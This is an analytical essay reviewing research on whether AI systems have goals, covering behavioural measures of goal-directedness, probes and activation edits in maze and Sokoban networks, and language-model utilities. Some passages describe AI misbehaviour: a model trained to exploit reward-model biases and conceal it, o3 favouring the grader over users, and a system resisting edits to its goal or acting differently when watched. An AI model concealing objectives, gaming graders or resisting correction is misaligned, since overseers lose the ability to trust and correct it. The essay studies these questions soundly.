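The AI safety researcher Nate Soares used the dispositional reading to make a prediction about future AI in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Some people had pointed out that language models did not seem to want much, and asked when those who had expected AI "agents" would change their minds. Soares replied that AI was also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with lots of foreshadowing, and claimed that this was more or less the same fact as its apparent lack of wants.

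Having a goal on the dispositional reading is the same as what Soares calls wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense". We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk as though it had goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares argues that long projects go wrong in ways nobody can list beforehand, so a system that switched to a new target after each setback would rarely finish one. A system that does finish them must therefore keep returning to some target whatever happens, which is what he means by wanting. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and chess programs already want checkmate to some extent, since they reach it however their opponents move.

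Soares calls the connection almost tautological, but it still excludes some systems. The lookup table on the grid stops reaching the exit once someone puts a wall in its way, so no system like it could complete a project full of unexpected obstacles.

He adds that the target may not be the one the developers trained for, just as people do not generally aim to spread their genes. He also warns that people who try to shut down a system that is very good at removing obstacles become another obstacle.

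This last step does not follow from the definition. A system could work around broken software and missing parts without working around its users' objections. A critical reviewer of the essay suggested that an AI might also want to act with integrity, and that this could outweigh its wish to finish the task when the two conflict. Developers might design its desire to finish so that it excludes betraying people. Or people could decide not to build AIs that carry out long projects on their own. The reviewer thought all three options raised plenty of difficulties, but complained that Soares had not discussed any of them.

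### Planning for someone else's goal

Other readers objected that a system can plan for a goal without having it. A language model might give excellent advice on how to get X despite the obstacles, and if someone connected it to the right machinery, X would happen. But if the user asked about Y instead, the model would plan for Y just as readily. These readers argued that such a model would be an adequate tool for long tasks without wanting anything in the sense that arguments about risk require.

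One defender of Soares replied that a system that wanted whatever its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but would still want something. Soares had claimed that doing long tasks goes together with wanting, but not that the wants must be hidden or uncontrollable. Whether the wants would stay visible and controllable was a separate question, and the defender doubted that they would if developers used a lot of reinforcement learning.

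The two sides are partly describing different systems. The model by itself doesn't bring about any particular outcome, because the outcome it plans for changes with the prompt. But if a program repeatedly prompts the model for the next step towards X and carries out the answers, the program and the model together pursue X past many obstacles. By Soares's definition, the combination then wants X even if the model does not. It is the combination that acts in the world, and the model's lack of goals doesn't guarantee that the combination is safe.

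It still matters that someone can redirect the combination by editing one line, because a system that accepts the edit doesn't behave like an agent guarding its goal. But replacing X would stop the system from achieving X, so a very thorough answer to "what is the next step towards X?" might include preventing the edit. The objection therefore shows that a capable planner need not have a goal of its own, but not that asking it to plan for our goals is safe.

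### Whether all behaviour maximizes something

The triviality objection, which Rohin Shah pressed in 2018, applies to any attempt to read goals from behaviour. A utility function that gives 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to everything else fits any system, just as a behavioural objective can be fitted to a bottle cap. Finding a function that fits is therefore no evidence that the system has a goal.

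The usual answer is that attributing a goal to a system is useful only if it gives a shorter description than a list of what the system does, and predicts cases that nobody used in choosing the goal. In the five-by-five grid, listing one of four directions for each of the 24 squares takes 48 bits, while specifying which of the 25 squares the program heads for takes about 5. On 16 of the squares, going up and going right are equally short, and specifying the program's choice on each of them takes another 16 bits, for a total of 21. If the program always goes up when it can, one bit is enough for all 16 choices. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, the list would take about 20,000 bits, but the destination and this rule for ties would take about 15. On either grid, the description by destination must also include a definition of a shortest route, which takes the same number of bits whatever the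 grid's size.

A trivial utility function doesn't shorten the description, because writing it down requires the whole list. Dennett considers a similar trick, in which someone gives each picture a name and sends only the name. This doesn't shorten the message either, because names for every possible picture of 900 dots have to be 900 bits long.

The trivial function also cannot be used to predict behaviour. Someone who has seen 20 of the 24 entries in the table can define a function that fits all 20, but it leaves the other four open. The hypothesis that the program heads for the top right corner limits each of those four to one or two directions, so checking them could show that the hypothesis is wrong.

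A short description can still be wrong about new situations. "It heads for the exit" and "it heads for the top right corner" are about equally short and fit the table equally well until someone moves the exit. This answer to the triviality objection rules out empty attributions, but several substantial ones can remain.

### A measure of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Under this measure, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimizing that function.

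Calculating it requires a prediction of what a system with a given utility function would do, and goal-directed systems can be more or less competent. For every level of expected utility that a system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. When there is only one decision to make, these policies have the form

π_β(a|s) = exp(β · u(a, s)) / Σ exp(β · u(a′, s))

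where u(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the policy picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more often. The score is then

MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n) ]

where n is the number of actions and E is the average over what the system actually does. The score measures how much better the goal predicts the behaviour than random guessing does. Where a system makes several decisions in a row, the calculation adds up the differences and lets the predicted policy take later decisions into account.

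In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and can go towards the cheese or away from it. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The policy that predicts this best has β = log 3, or about 1.1, and also goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is

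0.9 · log 0.9 + 0.1 · log 0.1 = −0.33

For a random guess, it is log 0.5, or −0.69. The difference is 0.37 nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The same calculation gives the following scores:

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

One can read the score as an amount of evidence. If the mouse makes ten trips and goes to the cheese on nine of them, a policy that chooses the cheese 90% of the time makes that record about 40 times as probable as coin-flipping does. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.7, which is ten times the score of 0.37.

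A mouse that avoids cheese 90% of the time is as unlikely to be moving at random as one that seeks it 90% of the time. This explains the last row of the table, which may look odd. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance.

Multiplying the utility function by ten doesn't change the score, as it shouldn't, because the units of utility are arbitrary. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect. To avoid triviality, they measure goal-directedness only with respect to chosen variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leave out the system's own actions. If they included the actions, every deterministic system could get the maximum score. For the same reason, they write that we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language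 model is towards the text it writes. We would have to choose something the text affects, such as whether a program passes its tests.

### Why the measure does not identify terminal goals

When researchers don't know what a system's goal might be, they can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, using a neural network to represent the candidate utility functions. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and examined the best policy for each version of the reward. The score for that reward fell as the goal grew, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the highest score over all the candidates stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares alone. The search therefore gave a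 narrower goal a higher score than the goal for which the policy was optimal.

The measure also has trouble distinguishing ends from means. Suppose an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent is then at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. They call tomorrow's state a pseudo-terminal goal, because controlling it as a means looks exactly like valuing it for its own sake. This makes goal-directedness easier to detect, since there is no need to wait until next week for evidence, but it also means a high score cannot show that a goal is terminal.

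To see the difference, someone would have to break the link between tomorrow and next week and check whether the agent still cared about tomorrow. It is equally difficult to tell whether a grader's approval is a terminal goal for a model. On the dispositional reading, "utility function" can therefore refer to something in ordinary behaviour, to a calculable degree, but "terminal goal" can refer only to what the system would do in unusual situations that people may never observe.

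Another limitation MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge is that the score depends on which situations a system encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different places. They suggest that studying a network's internal algorithms might one day identify its goals in a way that holds up better when circumstances change. For now they consider behavioural measures more practical, although theirs requires running other policies in the system's environment and may be infeasible to calculate for large systems.

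### How much depends on the person measuring

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. A goal can always have one more condition added to it, and they see no general way to tell whether a system has the goal with the condition or without it. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat it now or keep it for later, or only to stop feeling hungry. A tennis player who wins a match may have wanted to win, or to win within a certain time.

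An experimenter can often test a particular condition. If the mouse ignores the cheese after a large meal of something else, it probably wanted food. But every experiment leaves other conditions untested, and the result from the grid with the cliff shows that this is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. An AI system that aims to finish a task and one that aims to finish it while someone is watching may behave identically in every observed test.

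Their strangest example replaces the cheese with a black hole. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes, so a mouse that wants to reach the hole behaves no differently from one that moves at random. MacDermott and colleagues' formula does give an answer here. The score is zero however the mouse moves, because every policy earns the same expected utility and the most random of them is a coin flip. This seems right if the score measures evidence, since the mouse's movements give no evidence that it wants to reach the hole.

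But Rajcic and Søgaard argue more fundamentally that the answer depends on how one models the situation, and the example illustrates this. Suppose the modeller records which side the mouse falls in from. A mouse that always goes left then scores 0.69, the maximum, for a utility function that ranks the left side higher. The mouse's behaviour is the same, but its score has risen from the minimum to the maximum because the modeller recorded one more detail.

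They also object that the standard model's environment contains no decision-makers other than the agent. They imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best action depends on what the other expects, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. An AI that suspects it is being tested is in a similar position, because its best action depends on what the testers will conclude from it.

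Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a score describes only how well a model fits a system, and can't reveal an objective property of the system. This seems too strong, because a score can depend on researchers' choices without being a matter of opinion. The speed of a train also depends on whether it is measured from the platform or from another train, but people who measure from the same place will get the same answer. Likewise, researchers who agree on the environment, the options and the variables will all give the 90% mouse a score of 0.37.

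These choices make it easy to miss a goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system strongly directed towards something nobody thought to measure will get a misleadingly low score. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system is harmless. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions, but would rather watch how AI systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents. Simulations don't require researchers to specify a goal in advance, though someone still has to decide which situations to simulate.

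### Whether language models have desires

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein apply these ideas to language models. They consider a view they call interpretationism, which they associate with Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour and that behaviour is complex enough, and what happens inside the system is not directly relevant.

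The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gives a precise version of this view. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief were true. This improves on the simpler dispositional reading because it allows that a mouse running to an empty cupboard can want cheese, if it believes the cheese is there. But it gives the interpreter more freedom. When the table on the grid pushes against a wall, we could say that it doesn't want to reach the exit, or that it wants to but believes there is no wall. Dennett thought that one could still refute an interpretation by forcing its defenders into more and more far-fetched excuses of this kind.

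One doubt about language models is that they may not act at all, since they only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models already control robot arms, and that people do much of their work in text. We would readily attribute desires to a person who could act only by typing. They find better evidence in coding agents, which divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test the code, and change their plans when something fails. It seems natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the code and wants to satisfy the user.

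Several features of these agents weaken the case. Their goals come from a user's instructions, so the desires we attribute to them may only restate those instructions. Many begin each session with no memory of the last, and so don't build up beliefs as a person does. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière's argument that current alignment training creates shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. Pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions all influence what an agent does, with no clear ranking among them. The agent may therefore have a patchwork of dispositions and no coherent set of desires, much as shard theorists would expect.

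Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single end by different means. They suggest two replies. One is that every conversation creates a separate agent. The agent that plays chess with someone on Tuesday wants to win, and the poetry the model wrote on Monday is irrelevant because a different agent wrote it. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it does not always say what it believes.

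These replies have different consequences for arguments about AI risk. If each conversation is a separate agent, a desire may last only as long as the conversation, and anyone who argues that an AI will pursue one goal for years needs to explain what carries the goal from one session to the next. If a stable goal lies beneath the variation, the usual arguments apply more directly, but someone must show that the goal is there. Almost anything a model says could be an attempt to please somebody, so proponents of the hypothesis have to specify in advance which responses it rules out. Højmark and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on o3 by setting users' wishes against the grader's, and found that the model increasingly followed the grader's.

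Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires, and they call for more research on whether a model's plans in games stay the same when the prompt changes. They think the question is easier for philosophers who, like Fodor, require mental states to be internal representations with the right effects on behaviour. We have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but we can examine everything that happens inside them.

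## What researchers find when they look inside networks for goals

Most experiments on network internals establish something weaker than an objective that someone could find and replace. Their results can support any of four claims, which form a ladder because each is harder to show than the one before:

- Someone can read information about a goal from the network's activations.
- Changing that information changes what the network does.
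- Changing it redirects the network, so that it uses its abilities to bring about something else from many starting points.
- The same structure controls the network's behaviour in every context.

The planner on the five-by-five grid shows why each claim needs its own evidence. An investigator who saw its memory only as a list of numbers might find the ones that store the exit's position. That would not show that the planner uses them, since the memory might also hold facts it doesn't use, such as the colour of the walls. Overwriting the map with random numbers would change the planner's moves, but perhaps only by making it walk into walls. Editing the line that scores routes to favour the centre would send the planner there from any square, but it might also have a separate routine for returning to a charger when its battery ran low, which the edit would not change. So we need evidence that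 changing something redirects the planner before we call it an internal objective, and evidence that it controls behaviour in every context before we call it "the" utility function.

### What probes recover from a language model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues used probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while it moved an agent through grids written as text (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). The model could see the whole grid, with the goal marked by the letter G, and chose one step at a time.

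The researchers first compared the model's moves with the shortest routes. On grids of 7 by 7 squares, 97% of its moves were optimal, and on grids of 15 by 15, 79% were. It made no mistakes on open grids but got only 67% of moves right in mazes without loops. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as preferring to go right.

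The model did tend to pick up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. A system that planned only for the goal in its prompt would have no reason to detour for a useless key, so this behaviour looks more like a learned tendency competing with the task.

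For the probes, the researchers recorded activations at the last three tokens before the model began to reason and the last three before it gave its answer. Each probe took these activations and a square's coordinates and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A probe with a hidden layer classified about 70% of squares correctly. On grids where it reached 76%, a linear probe reached only 39%. The probe with a hidden layer correctly labeled nearly all the goal squares, but it also labeled squares around them as goals. Its top prediction for the goal's location was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

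Information about the goal's location is therefore readable, but this is a modest finding, because the location was in the prompt and a model told to avoid G would need it just as much.

The researchers also tested whether the model acted on the map that the probe recovered. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map, so some of the model's errors may come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, because on an open grid two of the four directions usually lead closer to any given square. Of the moves that were wrong on the recovered map, 61% to 87% were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size, so the recovered map was evidently missing information that the model used.

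Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first five moves right in 7.3% of runs, using activations recorded before reasoning. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, or about 0.3% if the guesses never doubled back. The activations therefore seem to contain something like a rough plan.

After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the map read by the probes fell from 75% to 60%, but predictions of the next move improved from 42% to 66%. Plans of up to four moves were easier to read after reasoning, while longer plans were easier to read before it. Arghal and colleagues think that the model's representations shift from the layout of the grid towards the choice of the next step. However, the model could still access the grid in its prompt, so it may not have lost the information that the probes could no longer find at those three tokens.

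Researchers have also looked for something closer to value. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small set of neurons accounts for much of what probes can read about reward. Some of them, which the paper calls value neurons, track how well things are likely to turn out from the current point in a solution. Others, which it calls dopamine neurons, track the temporal-difference error, the amount by which a new step changes that forecast:

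δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the forecast, r is any reward for the step, and γ is the discount, as in value iteration. Without discounting, if a line of algebra raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 40% to 70% and brings no immediate reward, the error is about +0.3. Researchers can use the value neurons to predict a model's confidence before it writes an answer, and the dopamine neurons to choose between possible next steps.

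A terminal goal requires a counterpart of r, but such neurons, like AlphaZero's forecasts, would give a network only a counterpart of V. A forecast of success also doesn't have to motivate anything, just as a student may know she is going to fail an exam without caring whether she passes.

### Edits that do not redirect the network

To test whether GPT-OSS-20B used the information the probes had decoded, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activations with those from a second grid, in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. They chose pairs of grids with no optimal first move in common, so a successful replacement would be obvious. In 456 runs, replacing activations in any one of three layers never changed the move, even when the replaced activations were at the tokens that described the altered squares.

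Replacing the activations in all the layers at once did change the move when the researchers did this at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the token just before the answer. But this is little evidence about goals. Replacing the activations at the grid's tokens is practically the same as changing the prompt, because whatever the model later takes from those tokens comes from the second grid. Replacing them at the last token supplies the other run's answer. Arghal and colleagues accept that the causal role of what their probes found remains open, so their study supports only the first claim on the ladder.

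An edit can also change behaviour without giving the system a new goal. For *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, researchers replaced some of a robot policy's internal representations with those from a run with a different instruction. They kept the robot's observations and the random noise in its choices the same. The robot's predicted actions changed, but the researchers could not establish that the actions had become usefully directed at the other instruction's target. Counting only how often the actions changed would have made the experiment look like a success. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and do not rule out that the representations influence the robot's goal.

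### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides a better example of redirection. It examines a network of 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

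The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at some square. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71% of the time, and taking three distances into account raised this to 82%. One was the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, which still helped predict the outcome after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to get there. Cheese just behind a wall may be thirty steps away, and an efficient planner would base its choice on the number of steps. The network seems to have responded partly to how near the cheese looked.

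The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid over the maze, with high values where the cheese is. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. The network's preferred move where the routes separated changed 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and 40% of the time when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

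Setting one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network to a high value was often enough to make the network go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that led straight there. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the network would follow a ten-step route without deviating about 3% of the time, although it could also arrive after a few wrong turns. The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must also use mechanisms that the researchers did not find.

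Other edits worked in only one direction. Subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it didn't make the network more likely to do so. A similar edit could strengthen the pull of the top right corner but not weaken it. The two working edits didn't interfere with each other when the researchers applied them together.

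Mini and colleagues concluded that the network's goals are redundant, distributed and retargetable, and that policy networks in general may be well understood as pursuing several goals that depend on context. Shard theory would predict this, and Turner himself supervised the work. A fixed utility function might also assign value to both the cheese and the corner, and make cheese that was too far away not worth pursuing. But it would not easily explain the effect of straight-line distance, or why one edit can weaken the pull of the cheese and another can strengthen the pull of the corner.

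It is less clear that the edits changed the network's goal. The channels represent where the cheese is, so editing them resembles moving the exit on the planner's map. The planner would walk to the wrong square, but it would still be looking for the exit. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese's activations often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The network also ignored cheese that an edit had placed far from the top right, as it often ignored real cheese there. The edits therefore redirect the network considerably, but largely by changing how it represents the maze. Wentworth's plan to retarget a network's search would require changing what the network searches for.

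The network may also not show what a more capable one would do. One of the researchers thought search was very hard to represent in a network of this type, which passes each image through its layers once and keeps no record of earlier steps. The network was large enough for its task, however, since a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to reach the cheese nearly every time in training.

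### Plans in Sokoban

Networks that can store intermediate results seem to learn something like search. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in search or model of the rules. The network runs the same three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move.

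The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe read only that square's 32 activations in one layer. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed trails that usually led from boxes to targets. The trails grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network changed them when a route turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps.

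To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the first step towards the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with vectors from untrained probes.

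| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same, untrained probe | Box takes long route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

These edits change the agent's route, but the boxes still end up on the targets. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of an internal plan, but weaker evidence about the goal that the plan serves.

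Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design builds its plans. They found 59 channels in which a high activation on a square means the agent or a box will leave that square in a certain direction. Suppose a box is five squares to the left of a target. The network first activates "push right" near the box and near the target. Its weights then copy these activations along the row, one square at a time, until they meet. An obstacle produces negative activation, which spreads back along the planned path and erases it. If two routes for the same box survive, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

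Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the proportion of levels the network solved by 58%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 11%. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but multiplying by 1.4 the weights that extend paths let it solve a 40 by 40 board. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained independently.

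They also compared their channels with earlier probes. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement produced the intended move 53% of the time, while edits based on a probe for that movement did so 21% of the time. The probe had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the agent's plans. A good prediction can rely on activations that have no effect, which is a practical reason to separate the first two claims on the ladder.

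Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found a mesa-optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues had described in 2019 without any clear example. They argue that the path activations work somewhat like values, because targets spread positive activation along a path, obstacles spread negative activation, and the network chooses the path with the strongest activation. These values differ from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step. The activations do not record path length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route's segments meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer one.

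This result supports Turner's point that a network's training reward does not necessarily become its target. It also fits much of what Hubinger and colleagues meant by an objective, because scores inside the network help to select its plans. But the preference for short routes comes from the timing of the calculation, so editing a score could not remove it. The nearest thing to the network's larger goal is in its weights, which start a path wherever a target appears. Marking an ordinary square as a target would give the network false information about where a target is, as the edits did to the maze-solver. Giving the network a new goal would require changing which objects start a path.

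The question of whether one structure governs every context hardly arises for a network that only plays Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but they leave open whether planning would emerge in networks and environments generally. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

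### An objective that researchers put there

Researchers at Anthropic deliberately gave a language model an objective that applied in many contexts. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes how they first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, for example, reward models liked recipes to contain chocolate even when it was unsuitable. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and to keep quiet about doing so. It also exploited biases that this second stage had left out, so it had apparently learned something more general than a list of separate habits.

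Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not. One method used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that often have recognizable meanings. Others involved searching the training data and prompting the model in unusual ways, so interpretability alone does not explain the audit's success.

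Finding features about the biases of reward models shows that this information can be read from inside the model, but the features might be part of what the model knows about the invented documents rather than part of what makes it exploit the biases. The evidence for a single objective would be much stronger if suppressing one structure stopped the model from adding chocolate to recipes and from exploiting all the other biases, while leaving its knowledge of them intact. Even then, because the researchers set out to create the objective, their experiment shows that a language model can learn to pursue one across many contexts, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

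### Why a search might find nothing

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved separating two groups of points. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the goals were not directly encoded in the weights.

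But the weights determine everything a network does, so they must contain the information. Anyone could probably have identified the task by giving each network some points from both tasks and checking which it sorted correctly. The classifier struggled because reordering a layer's units changes the weights but not the behaviour. Ten units have over 3.6 million possible orders, and a classifier that sees the weights as a plain list would have to learn that all of them are equivalent. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the classifier's limitations might explain the result, though they favour a deeper explanation.

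The experiment also doesn't rule out that activations carry information about goals. The probes in the maze and Sokoban studies read activations from one network at a time. Each unit keeps its place in the network from one input to the next, so a probe can learn what that unit responds to. A probe that works on one network may well fail on another, but researchers can look for units that play the same role elsewhere. Taufeeque and colleagues extended their findings to other Sokoban networks this way, labelling each channel by the future moves it predicted.

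Rajcic and Søgaard's deeper explanation is multiple realizability, the idea in philosophy that very different mechanisms can produce the same mental state or behaviour. Two systems might both pursue cheese but have little in common inside, and one system might pursue it by several mechanisms at once. The maze network is an example of the second case, with 11 channels that tracked cheese and evidently other mechanisms too. A researcher who disables one mechanism therefore can't assume that the goal is gone.

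A system may also pursue a goal without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study in which mice learned the general structure of a task, and their brain activity tracked how far they had progressed through it. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that an animal with such a representation doesn't need to represent the goal separately. If a network worked the same way, a probe for the goal's identity might find nothing, even though the network reliably reached the goal.

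Their last objection is externalism, the view that what a state is about depends partly on the world outside. Their example is a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. As with Fodor's frog, it is unclear what to call the mouse's goal, and examining its brain would not settle this. But someone who understood the brain could predict that the mouse would run towards a yellow sponge.

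## Whether model behaviour is consistent enough to attribute a goal

The dispositional reading requires a network's behaviour to be consistent, though it doesn't require researchers to agree about what the network represents. If a system pursued one outcome today and another tomorrow, and nothing in its situation explained the change, "its goal" would have nothing to refer to. Studies have found that language models are quite consistent when they choose between simple options, but much less consistent when they carry out long tasks.

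### Choices that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a language model's choices fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then showed models two at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked most questions ten times and in both orders, and fitted the results to this formula:

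P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here μ(x) is the average utility of x, σ²(x) is how much that utility varies between occasions, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. Suppose every σ² is 0.5, and a model picks a horse over a kayak 84% of the time and a New York apartment over a horse 84% of the time. The horse is then one unit of utility above the kayak, and the apartment is one unit above the horse. That puts the apartment two units above the kayak, so the model should pick the apartment over the kayak 98% of the time.

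Because the formula makes such predictions, it could have fit badly. It must account for choices between 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes using two numbers per outcome. Across 23 models, the fitted utilities of larger models more accurately predicted choices not used in the fitting. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

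The utilities of larger models also came closer to obeying the expected-utility rule for gambles, even when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states as means to others. They described 20 situations in which each of two starting states could lead to a good or a bad final state. For example, working hard might or might not lead to a promotion. In larger models, the utilities of the starting states were closer to what they would be if the model valued those states only for the final states they could lead to. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, so the models' utilities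 reflect some knowledge of causes. But the researchers decided which states counted as final, and a promotion may itself be a means to something else, so the test doesn't identify a terminal goal.

The results are good evidence that "utility function" can refer to something in a large model's choices. It is less clear how far that function guides the model's other behaviour. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time.

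Mazeika and colleagues also claim that the utilities exist inside the models. They trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations, and in larger models the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the information can be read from the activations, but a model that only represented how desirable most people find each outcome would contain much the same information. The researchers changed a model's utilities by retraining it, not by editing what the probes had found. Retraining Llama-3.1-8B to answer like a simulated assembly of US citizens raised its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions from 73% to 91%. Its answers to open questions matched its top-ranked option 37% of the time before the retraining and 30% afterwards.

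### How much depends on the question

Some models choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for, and others do the same with "B". This became rarer as models grew, but it still happened in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when two outcomes were close in value. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this preference for a letter as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow "neither". They averaged the choices over both orders, which gives each outcome 50% if a model picks "A" both times, and found that this made the utilities fit much better.

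We would also expect the better fit if the models had weak preferences that the labels outweighed. Suppose a model adds one unit of utility to whatever is labelled "A". It will then choose "A" in both orders even if one outcome is half a unit better, and averaging over the two orders will hide the preference. Allowing the answer "no preference" would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, a model making a real decision sees the options in only one order, so the order may determine its choice when the options are close.

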